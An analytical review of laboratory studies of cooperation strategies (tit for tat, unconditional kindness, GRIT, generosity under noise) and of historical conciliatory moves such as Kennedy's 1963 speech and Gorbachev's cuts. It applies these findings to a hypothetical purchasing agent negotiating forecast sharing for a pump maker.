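*The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, a 1967 report by Keiffer and Deutsch from Teachers College, Columbia University, lists half a dozen studies in which unconditional cooperators fared badly. One is *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games*, by Shure, Meeker and Hansford (1965). The people who exploited the cooperators in these studies wanted to do well for themselves or to beat the other side, so the results may not hold for everyone.

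Keiffer and Deutsch then ran a larger comparison with 192 people, aged 18 to 55, from the college, the university and the actors' union in New York. They told the volunteers to make as much money as possible. Each side gained 10 cents if both cooperated and lost 10 cents if both defected. If only one side cooperated, it lost 20 cents and the defector gained 20. The scripted partner always cooperated, never cooperated, or played tit for tat.

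The game had six forms. One was the ordinary game for two people, one was for three people, and one was for two groups of three who had to agree on each choice. The other three had the same payoffs as the ordinary game, but players saw what each of their own choices would add to or take from each side's total, rather than a table of joint results. In version C, for example, cooperating gave a player 10 cents and did nothing to the other side, while defecting gave the player 20 cents and took 30 from the other side.

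The table shows how often volunteers cooperated over 30 rounds and, in brackets, roughly what the scripted partner would have earned per round at those payoffs. It leaves out the three-person game.

| Form of the game | Partner always cooperated | Partner played tit for tat | Partner never cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% (−2.8¢) | 72% (+4.4¢) | 27% (−2.0¢) |
| Two groups of three | 34% (−9.7¢) | 63% (+2.7¢) | 11% (−6.8¢) |
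| Version A | 19% (−14.3¢) | 33% (−3.3¢) | 32% (−0.5¢) |
| Version B | 28% (−11.5¢) | 57% (+1.4¢) | 33% (0¢) |
| Version C | 87% (+6.2¢) | 45% (−1.0¢) | 32% (−0.5¢) |

In the ordinary game, a partner that always cooperated drew twice as much cooperation as one that never did, but earned slightly less. With these payoffs, always cooperating earns more than never cooperating only if it raises the other side's cooperation by more than 33 percentage points, and here the increase was about 30. A principal should therefore judge a friendly policy by what it earns, because a policy can win over many counterparts and still lose money on the rest.

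The individual comparisons are weak, because each figure comes from only six people or groups. Chance could easily produce the difference between 57 and 72 per cent in the ordinary game, which is about one standard error. The pattern across games is more convincing. In the five forms where tit for tat did better, including the three-person game, it drew cooperation 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 38 per cent for constant kindness. Adding version C narrows the gap to 55 against 47 per cent.

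According to Keiffer and Deutsch, constant kindness is weak because it rewards whatever the other side happens to do first, which gives them no reason to change. In the ordinary game, one volunteer cooperated with the kind partner in all 30 rounds and another in only one. Tit for tat rewards cooperation and punishes defection. Of the six volunteers who faced it in that game, five cooperated at least 19 times and the sixth cooperated once.

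Version C was the exception, perhaps because defection looked so greedy there. Defectors could see that they were taking 30 cents from someone else to gain an extra 10. Most volunteers began by cooperating, and the kind partner rewarded them for it. A volunteer who gave in to temptation against tit for tat soon saw the partner defect too, and may have concluded that greed was acceptable. Keiffer and Deutsch devised this explanation after seeing the results and had no data to support it. If it is right, the pump maker's agent could make exploitation less likely by saying plainly what it would lose if the lift maker booked its busiest week, though a predatory counterpart could use the same information to choose its target.

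Groups cooperated with the kind partner 60 per cent of the time in the first five rounds and 20 per cent in the last five, perhaps because their members had worked out together that it would never retaliate. Individuals in the ordinary game stayed close to 60 per cent throughout. This suggests that conciliatory moves may be riskier for an agent facing a firm than for one facing a person, although the overall difference between groups and individuals was not statistically significant.

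A promise of constant kindness can work less well on people who like the person making it. *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1967) describes an experiment by Yakov Epstein in which each of 60 volunteers could earn 20 cents a round by making a choice that supposedly gave another person an electric shock. That person had asked them to make the harmless choice and promised to make it every time in return. Among volunteers who faced no punishment, those who had been led to like the other person made the harmless choice 4.8 times on average, compared with 11.5 times for those who had been led to dislike the person.

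Epstein had predicted neither result. He proposed that volunteers made the harmful choice as a way of suggesting a more profitable arrangement, in which the two would take turns earning the money, because they thought the likeable person was intelligent enough to learn it. A counterpart that responds badly to a generous offer may sometimes be trying to negotiate a different arrangement.

### Self-protection and punishment

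A partner can resist exploitation without retaliating. Deutsch and three colleagues tested this in 1967 with a game that let players do more than cooperate or defect. One scripted partner turned the other cheek, answering hostility with generosity. A deterrent partner punished hostility. A non-punitive partner protected itself so that hostility did not pay, but never retaliated. Two "reformed sinners" began aggressively, then one switched to turning the other cheek and the other to the non-punitive strategy.

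The non-punitive partner drew the most cooperation. Deutsch suggested that the best response to hostility is to avoid both returning it and letting the hostile party gain from it. The pump maker's agent followed this principle in the worked example of GRIT when it booked capacity for its other busy weeks but did not book any it could not use.

Deutsch repeated this experiment because men and women had been unevenly divided between the partners, and because the results had matched his expectations so well that he worried the experimenters had influenced the volunteers. The second time, he automated the procedure and almost eliminated contact between experimenters and volunteers. The results were much the same, with few differences between men and women, except that the reformed sinner that turned the other cheek drew rather less cooperation. An agent that has been aggressive should probably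 not expect sudden, unlimited kindness to repair the relationship.

In the first experiment, the researchers also had to discard data from volunteers who cooperated so steadily that they never saw how their partner would respond to hostility. The comparison therefore describes only people who showed at least some hostility. A purchasing agent that deals mainly with honest firms would see smaller differences between these strategies.

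*Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976) examined retaliation that came before a peace offer. In a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, 60 women first threatened a scripted opponent with a 10-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When they carried out a threat, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from them in return. The opponent then switched to sending a series of honest promises to cooperate.

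Women whose opponent had retaliated equally, by taking 10 points, cooperated more at first than those who had lost 5 or 20 points. But the advantage faded, and an opponent that had never retaliated was not significantly less effective than one that had retaliated equally. Lindskold and colleagues thought the effect faded because the opponent kept its promises even when the women exploited them. If so, an agent's response to exploitation during a peace campaign matters more than how firmly it behaved beforehand. The experiment did not test this directly, because none of the opponents punished exploitation while making their promises.

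### GRIT as a complete strategy

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested Osgood's proposal, GRIT, in 1968, but most of the laboratory evidence for it comes from the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his collaborators. They compared groups with individuals in 1978 and announcements with and without conditions in 1981. In 1983, they tested 87 people sorted into competitors and cooperators, and in 1988 they studied how 60 people bargained after playing a game. These experiments generally favoured GRIT.

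In a 1991 experiment by Betz, GRIT drew more conciliation than tit for tat, but people also exploited it more often. Both results follow from Osgood's rules. An agent that keeps making small concessions gives its counterpart more chances to reciprocate than one that stops after the first refusal, but also more chances to take a concession without returning it.

Whether GRIT's extra cooperation is worth the exploited concessions depends on the payoffs. With the usual payoffs, an exploited concession loses 1 point and a round of mutual cooperation gains 2, so GRIT gains points overall if it produces more than one extra round of mutual cooperation for every two extra exploited concessions. If each exploited concession lost 10 points, GRIT would need more than five extra rounds of mutual cooperation for each one. Success in a laboratory game played for pennies is therefore weak evidence that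 a campaign of large concessions would be worthwhile.

It is hard to tell which parts of GRIT increase cooperation, because a full GRIT partner differs from a tit-for-tat partner in several ways at once. An experiment that compares only these two partners can show which one people cooperate with more, but not whether GRIT's announcements would have worked without its persistence.

*Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1966) provides some indirect evidence for announcements. It analyses Prisoner's Dilemma games in which players recorded what they expected the other side to do. When the other side had just cooperated, players cooperated next 68 per cent of the time if they expected it to cooperate again, but only 27 per cent of the time if they expected it to defect.

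A friendly act therefore seems to do little unless it changes what the other side expects next, and an announcement can help with that. The figures do not prove that expectations cause cooperation, since people who intend to cooperate may also be more inclined to expect it from others. In Bracht and Feltovich's trust game, messages about future intentions hardly changed cooperation. Osgood's announcements have an advantage over those messages because the mover promises something specific and then visibly carries it out.

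The graduated part of GRIT has a separate experimental basis. In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), people played two rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could decide how to divide the stakes between the rounds. The theory assumes that some people are conditional cooperators, who benefit from making the first round smaller than the second, but not much smaller. That limit agrees with Kydd's model of reassurance, in which a trivial first step convinces nobody. Players learned to start small, which suggests that people can find a sensible ratio through experience. A purchasing agent and its counterpart might likewise agree on a schedule of forecasts before either sends one.

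### Forgiveness when moves go wrong

In the early experiments, every scripted move reached the other player as intended. Simulations had already suggested that strict tit for tat performs much worse when moves sometimes go wrong, and psychologists in Amsterdam tested whether this also happens when people play.

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (2002), had volunteers decide how many coins to give a partner in each round. In some exchanges, an error delivered fewer coins than the giver intended. One scripted partner returned exactly as many coins as it had received, and another returned one more. Errors lowered cooperation with the first partner, but the extra coin was enough to overcome this effect, so the second partner drew more cooperation when errors occurred.

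This partner always gave slightly more than it had received, whereas generous tit for tat forgives only occasionally. The extra amount is small, so the other player gains little in each round by exploiting it, and they have many chances to notice it because it comes every time.

Klapwijk and Van Lange, in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations* (2009), designed a more lifelike task, in which two people delivered parcels for each other through a virtual city. Each delivery could take up to 25 seconds. For every second it took, the person delivering earned €0.60 and the sender lost €1.40, so delivering faster helped the sender but reduced the deliverer's own earnings. Roadblocks sometimes added seven seconds to the partner's time. The volunteers knew that roadblocks existed but could not tell whether one had caused a particular delay.

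The first study had 204 participants and eight rounds. The scripted partner went first in each round. It always delivered quickly (in about 9 seconds), always delivered slowly (in about 22 seconds), or took about 17 seconds in the first round and then copied the participant's last delivery time. The table shows how many of the 25 seconds were left when participants delivered their parcels. More time left means more cooperation, up to a maximum of about 20 seconds.

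| Partner | No delays | Delays in 2 of 8 rounds | Delays in 4 of 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 12.8 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Copied the participant | 13.6 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Always slow | 6.4 | 6.2 | 8.7 |

Delays significantly reduced cooperation with the copying partner but not with the other two. They also reduced trust in the copying partner, from 4.0 on a seven-point scale without delays to 2.6 with frequent ones. Trust in the fast partner fell only from 4.0 to 3.4, a change that was not significant when the two levels of delay were combined.

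Klapwijk and Van Lange found it remarkable, given earlier research, that people did not exploit the partner that was always fast. They suggested that people are more impressed by kindness that takes effort than by a gift of virtual coins. Another possible reason is that constant kindness is easy to interpret, so an occasional delay raises little suspicion.

The result favours kindness less when earnings are counted. Without delays, participants took about 12 seconds to deliver a parcel for a partner that had taken about 9, so they returned somewhat less than they received. At the stated rates, the fast partner would have earned roughly €23 a round and the copying partner about €26, because both drew similar amounts of cooperation but the copying partner gave less in return.

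The study also measured whether conceding made a partner look weak. Participants rated the fast partner as weaker than the copying one, at 3.7 against 4.2 out of 7, but these ratings had almost no correlation with how much they cooperated. Participants who trusted the partner or believed it wanted both sides to do well tended to cooperate more. An advocate of holding firm could reply that participants had no way to demand more from a weak partner, since the most they could do was deliver slowly and the partner had no disputed claim to give up.

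The second study, with 122 participants, compared three partners. One copied the participant's last delivery time, one was four seconds faster than that, and one was four seconds slower. The game had nine rounds, three of which included delays for half the participants. Delays reduced trust in the copying partner from 4.2 to 3.2 but barely changed trust in the faster one, which was 4.3 without delays and 4.2 with them.

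Over all rounds, people did not cooperate significantly more with the faster partner than with the copying one. But when delays occurred, cooperation with the faster partner rose as the game went on, while cooperation with the copying partner showed signs of falling between the first three rounds and the next three. The game's nine rounds were too few to show whether the gap would have kept growing. By the same calculation as before, the faster partner still earned slightly less per round than the copying one when there were no delays.

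These two studies suggest that an agent that often misses files or messages should be modestly generous. The pump maker's agent could answer each month of forecasts with a month and a few days, which would limit its losses if the lift maker never gave anything extra. The agent should not assume that the gains from generosity will quickly make up for what it gives away, particularly in a short relationship.

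An AI agent may also need to be more generous when its counterpart represents an organisation. In *Coping with noise in social dilemmas*, Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues (2017) found that errors damaged cooperation more between groups than between individuals. People coped better with errors when they believed that the other side meant well, but they were less likely to believe this of another group. When two purchasing agents act for different firms, their supervisors may be similarly suspicious of a missing forecast.

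### How far the results carry over

Most of these games involved small sums. To test whether that mattered, researchers working with Deutsch had people play 20 rounds of the same Prisoner's Dilemma for different stakes. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 cent, 5 cents, 10 cents or a dollar. Players cooperated in an average of 7.7 rounds at 1 cent and about 6.3 at each of the higher stakes, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

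Imaginary money made a clearer difference. People who played for imaginary dollars cooperated in 9.2 rounds, while those who played for real ones cooperated in 6.3. Deutsch noted that this contradicted the common assumption that people compete in experiments only because nothing is at stake. Studies with hypothetical payoffs may therefore make people seem more cooperative than they are. The parcel experiments had this weakness because participants received a flat €5 and their hypothetical earnings only improved their chance of winning a gift certificate.

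Even in the 1960s, a dollar was far less than the $30,000 the pump maker could lose by revealing its whole forecast. The results probably apply better to a series of $500 steps, although $500 is also many times larger than any stake in these games.

Many of the volunteers were also students, who may not bargain like experienced buyers. The experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, too short to show the effects of a reputation built over years or a change in management. The volunteers played for themselves, whereas a purchasing manager who gives away a forecast may have to explain the decision to a superior, which could make both generosity and reciprocation less likely.

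Scripted partners make comparisons clean, but they cannot explain their moves or change their approach when it fails. Participants who suspect that they are playing against a program may also behave differently. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, avoided deception by telling participants that they were playing against robots and what rule the robots followed. The robots played grim trigger, which means they cooperated until the participant defected and then defected for the rest of the game. Because participants knew what their partner would do, the experimenters could separate people who made strategic mistakes from people who were biased for or against cooperation.

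Keiffer and Deutsch also found that one partner's conduct affected how volunteers treated the next, even though the volunteers believed they were dealing with someone new. The experimenters had planned to have each volunteer face every partner in turn, but because of this effect they analysed only the first 30 rounds, which reduced each comparison to six people or groups. In a real market, the same effect means that a firm's friendly move may fail because of how someone else recently treated the counterpart.

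Keiffer and Deutsch told volunteers that they would change partners after every 30 rounds. In theory, a strictly self-interested player who reasoned backward from the last round would never cooperate. Yet in the ordinary game, cooperation with the tit-for-tat partner rose from 47 per cent in the first five rounds to 80 per cent in the last five. An agent can therefore expect some cooperation from a human counterpart even in a relationship with a known end.

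### Getting out of mutual defection

Most of these experiments did not begin in a deadlock like that of the two purchasing agents. The predictions in Deutsch's 1966 report come closest. After both players had defected, a player cooperated in the next round 21 per cent of the time. The figure was 29 per cent when the player had defected and the other side had cooperated, and 55 per cent when both had cooperated.

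A single friendly move during a deadlock was therefore associated with an increase of only eight percentage points in the chance of a cooperative response. If the rounds were independent, a player who cooperated three times in a row would have had a 64 per cent chance of at least one cooperative response, compared with 51 per cent for one who defected all three times. The rounds are not independent, because some people hardly ever cooperate and others need only a little encouragement. The figures still suggest that one concession is too few for a fair test, and that an agent should not assume its concessions were the only cause when the other side cooperates.

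Persisting with concessions seems to achieve little when defection has no consequence. In Keiffer and Deutsch's ordinary game, people cooperated with the kind partner 57 per cent of the time in the first five of 30 rounds and only 60 per cent in the last five. The game did not test persistence combined with Osgood's other rules.

Better evidence for moving first comes from a game in which nobody followed a script. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, Cooper and Kagel had teams of two play against each other and studied what the partners said as they decided. Teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals did, and their cooperation was more stable. Cooperation increased mainly because teams cooperated unilaterally, hoping to persuade their opponents to do the same.

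The discussions also showed that the teams improvised. The strategies they talked about differed from those a standard statistical method inferred from their choices. An agent that watches only a counterpart's moves could similarly conclude that the counterpart is following a fixed rule when the people involved are still deciding what to do. Those people may respond to a new argument as well as to a new concession.

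The teams' success contrasts with the poor results of groups that faced a kind partner in 1967, probably because a real team could stop cooperating if its opponents took advantage. Team members could also explain to a doubtful teammate why a concession was worth trying, which a person playing alone has no need to do.

*Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen, 1987) reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and relations between states. Patchen recommended reciprocity as the general policy, and unilateral friendly moves to break out of mutual competition. He found that the experiments and the studies of states both supported this combination. His finding gives the pump maker's agent a reason to send the lift maker a small part of its forecast now, and to return to matching the lift maker's conduct once the two have begun to exchange information.

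## What happened when governments moved first

Governments have made conciliatory moves with far more at stake than volunteers have in laboratory games, but the results are harder to interpret because nobody can rerun a year of diplomacy without the friendly move to see what would have happened. Advocates of moving first often cite President Kennedy's speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war.

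### The summer of 1963

The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records two announcements. High-level talks on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests would soon begin in Moscow, and the United States, as a sign of good faith, would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so".

The Soviet government let its citizens hear the speech by no longer jamming Voice of America broadcasts, and *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed the full text, as Bunn recounts in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023). The table lists the main steps of the following months. The date of the bomber decision comes from Clinton St. Quarterly, and the dates of the hotline and the treaty come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy’s “Strategy of Peace” Speech*.

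| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 1963 | Speech and conditional halt to atmospheric tests | United States |
| 15 June | Halt to production of strategic bombers | Soviet Union |
| 20 June | Agreement on a crisis hotline between Washington and Moscow | Both |
| 25 July | Agreement to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space | Both, with Britain |
| 5 August | Signing of the test ban in Moscow | Both, with Britain |
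| 20 September | Proposal for a joint expedition to the Moon | United States |
| 9 October | Approval of wheat sales to the Soviet Union | United States |
| 17 October | United Nations resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit | Both supported it |
| December 1963 to April 1964 | Cuts in military budgets and in production of nuclear weapons material | Each separately |

On 26 July, the day after negotiators initialled the treaty, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. According to the U.S. State Department, he also said that the positions in it "should be made even stronger".

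The separate cuts in the last row come closest to what Osgood proposed. Bunn notes that the two governments consulted informally before each announcement but did not negotiate the cuts in detail or verify them. They also pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

### Etzioni's "experiment"

In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1970, first published as an article in 1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni interpreted these months as a trial of unilateral initiatives. The United States announced a step that left its deterrent intact, the Soviet Union answered with steps of its own, and agreements followed. Etzioni wrote that the critics' warnings "were not realized" (quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly).

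Soviet enthusiasm created a difficulty. Moscow began to offer initiatives of its own, so Washington had to reciprocate or let the new mood fade, and Etzioni thought Washington "could lose control of the experiment". He gave three reasons why the exchange was stalling by autumn: Western hopes for further agreements were running too high for the administration's comfort, allies (especially West Germany) were objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was about to begin.

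The mover stopped because the people it depended on would not support the next step, not because it was exploited. The pump maker's purchasing agent could get into the same position. Suppose it sends one month of its forecast, and the lift maker's agent replies by proposing to share a warehouse. If the pump maker's agent has no authority to agree, its refusal may make the earlier gesture look insincere. Before it moves first, it should know which replies its principal could accept.

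Etzioni may have ended his count of initiatives too early. In a 2013 article for the Belfer Center, Bunn pointed out that Etzioni had missed initiatives that continued under President Johnson. In April 1964, for example, Johnson and Khrushchev announced cuts in the production of weapons material on the same day. The exchange seems to have slowed in the autumn of 1963 without ending. Because Kennedy was assassinated on 22 November, no one can know whether he would have sped it up again after the 1964 election.

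The word "experiment" also suggests more planning than there may have been. Bunn says that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood found it listed twice in Kennedy's papers, once as a gift from a man in Ann Arbor, but that is poor evidence that Kennedy read it. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he did not hear of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. If Bundy was right, the summer of 1963 tested one friendly move and whatever the two governments improvised after it. It did not test Osgood's advice to continue when the other side does not respond, because Moscow replied within days.

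### How much of the response the speech caused

Some of the apparent exchanges were probably coincidences. Accounts of the summer often pair two decisions at the United Nations. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending observers to Yemen, and the United States supposedly responded by dropping the objection to Hungary's delegation that it had held since the Soviet invasion of 1956.

Newspapers of the time give a different order. The Press' *Hungary at U.N* (1963), from New Zealand, reported that the United States dropped its objection on 5 June, five days before the speech, and that its delegate cited a Hungarian amnesty for people arrested over the events of 1956. Papers Past's *Russian Proposals On Peace-Keeping* dates the Soviet objection over Yemen to the Saturday before the speech, when Moscow suddenly demanded that the Security Council review the plan first. The Press' *U.N.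 Observers To Go To Yemen* (1963) reported that the Council voted on 11 June and the Soviet Union abstained. Moscow had obtained the procedure it wanted, so its abstention may have had nothing to do with Kennedy. When two governments deal with each other every day, they do many friendly and hostile things, and it is easy to pick out a few afterwards that look like replies.

The test halt was also less of a change than it sounded. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was testing in the atmosphere when Kennedy spoke, so he promised that the United States would not be "the first to resume". The last American atmospheric test had been in November 1962 and the last Soviet one in December. Bunn counts a Soviet pause in testing as part of the response, but the Soviet Union had already gone more than five months without an atmospheric test. A government with hostile intentions could have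 made Kennedy's promise almost as easily, since it lapsed if anyone else tested. By the logic of costly signals, the halt alone should not have done much to convince Khrushchev that Kennedy's intentions were peaceful.

Kennedy took a political risk with the speech. The Columbus Dispatch called it an "appeasement cue". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he and his speechwriter Ted Sorensen hid the text from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment, in case officials tried to stop it. In March, as Bostdorff and Ferris recount in *John F. Kennedy at American University* (2014), a senator from Kennedy's own party had warned that concessions over a test ban would "invite the destruction of our country". A president who planned to return to confrontation had less reason to accept such criticism. The political risk was therefore probably better evidence of his sincerity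 than the halt, although the popularity he had gained from the missile crisis made the risk easier to take.

Khrushchev had already agreed to negotiate before the speech, so it cannot have persuaded him to. In *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) announced that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to hold the Moscow talks. The speech may still have affected how the talks went. Negotiators had failed to agree on a test ban for about eight years, and they succeeded 45 days after the speech.

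The missile crisis could explain both the speech and the response. Each leader had just come close to a war he did not want, which gave him a reason to seek an agreement whatever the other side said. The crisis also made it easier for Kennedy to be generous, because the Soviet Union had withdrawn its missiles and few people could mistake his speech for a retreat under threat. An agent that makes a similar gesture while its counterpart is still pressing a demand should not expect the same result.

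Kennedy also had unusually good information about what would please Khrushchev. In American University's *Norman Cousins* (2023), the historian Peter Kuznick describes how Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy after the crisis to propose an end to all nuclear tests and a non-aggression treaty between the two alliances. Kennedy's reply was lukewarm. At Kennedy's request, Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and peace activist, went to Moscow in December 1962 to convince Khrushchev that Kennedy also wanted better relations. After a second visit in April, Cousins reported that Khrushchev was frustrated. Kennedy asked what would reassure him, and Cousins recommended a speech, which he drafted. Kennedy's team also consulted the Soviet government informally before Kennedy gave it.

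This history makes 1963 weaker evidence for moving first without knowing how the other side will respond. Kennedy had far better reason to expect a friendly answer than the pump maker's agent has after two weeks of silence. The history also supports the easy precaution of asking, through someone both sides trust, what kind of gesture the counterpart would value.

Cousins's part in the story also raises the question of who moved first. From Moscow's point of view, Khrushchev had made the opening offers and the speech was a late reply. Horowitz, who was generally sceptical of unilateral initiatives, gave them some of the credit for both agreements, noting that the United States had first urged the hotline and the Soviet Union the test ban. When both parties believe they moved first, each may think it is the other's turn. An agent can reduce this risk by acknowledging the earlier offer it is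 responding to.

The treaty also fell short of the full test ban that Kennedy had announced as the goal of the Moscow talks, because it still allowed underground tests. An observer quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly said that the two sides signed it only because there was "a hole in it". Kennedy promised senators an active programme of underground tests to win their support, so the treaty stopped the fallout but not the development of weapons. Khrushchev probably gave up little with the bomber decision too, because he already preferred missiles. The summer therefore shows that small steps can bring small steps in return, but not that such an exchange can lead either side to give up something it values highly.

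The speech may also have influenced Americans. Bostdorff and Ferris argue that Kennedy's earlier anticommunist speeches had left him little room for compromise and that he had to persuade the public that a treaty with the Soviet Union was possible. It helped that tens of thousands of women had protested against testing in 1961, after scientists found radioactive strontium in breast milk. In September 1963, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. If the speech helped win that vote, it mattered even if it changed nobody's mind in Moscow. But public pressure faded once the treaty had removed the most obvious danger. According to The New York Review of Books, support for the disarmament campaign evaporated rapidly after the signing, and this may be another reason the exchange slowed in the autumn.

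On this evidence, the speech probably sped up an agreement that both leaders already wanted. That is useful to an agent facing a suspicious counterpart, but it offers little guidance on dealing with a predatory one.

### Other first moves

Six other moves, some by one government and some by several, varied more in how much the mover gave up and what it got in return.

| Move | What the mover gave up | Strength it kept | What followed |
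|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France accept Germany's claim to the Sudetenland, 1938 | An ally's border region and its fortifications | Their own forces | Further expansion, then war |
| Soviet Union agrees to leave Austria, 1955 | An occupation zone it had held for ten years | Troops elsewhere in Eastern Europe | Austrian neutrality and a summit, but no deal on Germany |
| Egypt's president visits Jerusalem, 1977 | Its refusal to deal openly with Israel, and much Arab support | Its army and its territorial claims | Return of the Sinai by 1982 |
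| Soviet Union stops nuclear tests, 1985–87 | About 18 months of testing | Its existing arsenal | No American halt |
| Soviet Union cuts its forces, 1988 | 500,000 troops | A large army and its nuclear deterrent | A treaty on conventional forces in 1990 |
| United States withdraws nuclear weapons, 1991 | Most of its short-range nuclear weapons | Its long-range missiles | Similar Soviet cuts |

All six moves were public, so publicity alone cannot explain why some of them worked better than others.

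In February 1955, the Soviet Union unilaterally dropped its demand that a treaty restoring Austria's independence wait for a settlement on Germany. The rest was negotiated, with Austria promising to be neutral and all four occupying powers withdrawing their troops by late October. The Soviet concession was easy to verify and hard to reverse, and it met a test President Eisenhower had set in 1953, when he named an Austrian treaty as one way for Moscow to prove its good faith. Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders at Geneva in July 1955. But if Moscow hoped that a neutral Austria would tempt West Germany away from the Western alliance, it failed, because West Germany joined NATO the same month the treaty was signed.

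Anwar Sadat took a much bigger step in November 1977, when he flew to Jerusalem and addressed Israel's parliament four years after Egypt and Israel had fought a war. The visit broke Osgood's rule against large, sudden opening steps, and Israel's chief of staff warned beforehand that it could be a trick. Sadat gave up no weapons or land, and he told the Israelis that peace required them to leave all the territory they had occupied in 1967. His sacrifice was political. Egypt's foreign minister resigned over the visit, the Arab League suspended Egypt in 1979, and Islamist officers and militants assassinated Sadat in 1981. A leader who wanted only to deceive Israel probably would not have accepted such risks.

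Sadat also had some private information, because Egyptian and Israeli envoys had met secretly in Morocco two months before his visit. Even so, talks stalled within weeks, and it took American mediation to produce a peace treaty in March 1979. An agent that judged the visit by the first month's results would have counted it as a failure.

The Soviet Union announced its nuclear test moratorium in the style Osgood recommended, but the United States did not match it. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests, including underground ones, on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Unlike Kennedy's halt, this one gave the other side a real chance to get ahead. Gorbachev invited the United States to stop testing too and extended the halt several times. The United States carried out more than twenty tests before the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

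Persistence did not help because the Reagan administration did not want a mutual halt. It thought it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones. Game theorists call it deadlock when a player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) describes work by George Downs and colleagues, who found that reciprocal strategies do not work in such a game, but that linking the dispute to another issue can. The pump maker's agent would face the same problem if the lift maker preferred to order alone. More forecasts would not help, and the agent would do better to offer something else.

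The moratorium did affect other Americans. In 1986 a private group of scientists set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban. The House of Representatives voted that summer to stop funding all but the smallest tests, but it dropped the measure before it became law. A conciliatory move can therefore influence people who advise or supervise a counterpart even when the counterpart refuses.

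In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. These forces could have led an invasion, so removing them reassured the West more than a promise could. Talks on conventional forces opened three months later and produced a treaty in 1990. But the cuts were only one of many changes. *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective* (Lebow, 1999) reports a consensus that Gorbachev's policies were the immediate cause of the Cold War's end, but objects that focusing on them frames the question too narrowly. *Explaining the End of the Cold War* (Suri, 2024) emphasizes both leaders and economic and social change.

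*Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) accepts that Gorbachev's use of GRIT helped to end the military confrontation, but adds that the Cold War was about more than that. A Soviet Union that could no longer afford its army would probably have cut it anyway, so the first move might have gained goodwill for cuts that were already coming. This is a good reason for an agent to announce a planned change as a concession before circumstances force it, provided it is honest about why it is making the change.

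The American withdrawals of 1991 drew the clearest reply. President George H. W. Bush announced in September that the United States would destroy most of its short-range nuclear weapons, take nuclear weapons off surface ships and take bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar reductions eight days later. Bunn calls the results the fastest nuclear arms reductions ever. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, so many of the American weapons had lost their purpose, and Bush was worried about who would control the Soviet Union's weapons as it broke up. He could therefore offer to give up weapons of little remaining use to the United States for a reply that it valued highly. To move quickly, both sides gave up the inspections that a negotiated treaty would have required.

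Munich is the standard example of conciliation that failed. In September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, a mainly German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Hitler occupied Prague in March 1939. That August, he told his generals that their enemies were worms and that he had seen them at Munich, and in September he invaded Poland. This fits the deterrence model, although Press found that German leaders paid more attention to the military balance.

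The Munich concession was very different from a graduated first step because it was made under threat, was large and practically irreversible, and gave Germany the fortifications that had protected Czechoslovakia. Some historians defend it as a way to gain time for British rearmament, but Germany was rearming too. The concession also harmed Czechoslovakia, whose government did not attend the conference where it was agreed. Someone who is not harmed by a concession is likely to make too many of them. A purchasing agent would make a similar mistake if it won the lift maker's goodwill by giving away another customer's place in the queue.

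### What studies of many cases found

Seven cases are too few to show how often governments reciprocate, especially when people remember them for being dramatic. Political scientists have therefore looked for patterns in much larger records.

The political scientist Russell Leng studied how states tried to influence each other in 40 militarized crises between 1816 and 1980. He reports in *Reciprocating Influence Strategies* (1993) that they tended to answer both accommodating and coercive moves in kind, and that states with a reciprocating strategy were the most successful at reaching a peaceful outcome. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, Leng found that states returned coercion more reliably than accommodation. Reciprocating worked better when states combined firmness with flexibility and stated their intentions clearly.

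If the counterpart returns 80 per cent of hostile acts but only 50 per cent of friendly ones, and both sides sometimes make mistakes, the relationship will drift toward hostility unless one side forgives more than strict reciprocity allows. Leng's earlier work suggests that after doing badly in one crisis, states tended to use more coercive strategies in the next, while those that did well repeated what they had done.

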